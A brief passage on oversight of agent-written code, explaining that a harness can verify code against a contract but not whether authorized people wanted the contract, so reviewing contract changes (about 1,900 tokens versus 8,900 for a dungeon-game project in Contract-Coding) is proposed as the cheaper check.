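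A harness can check that code matches a contract, but it can't check whether anyone with the authority to decide wanted what the contract contains. To establish that, a person or a trusted agent would have to review changes to the contract, which is less work than reviewing the code. For the dungeon game in Contract-Coding, the contract was about 1,900 tokens and the project was about 8,900.
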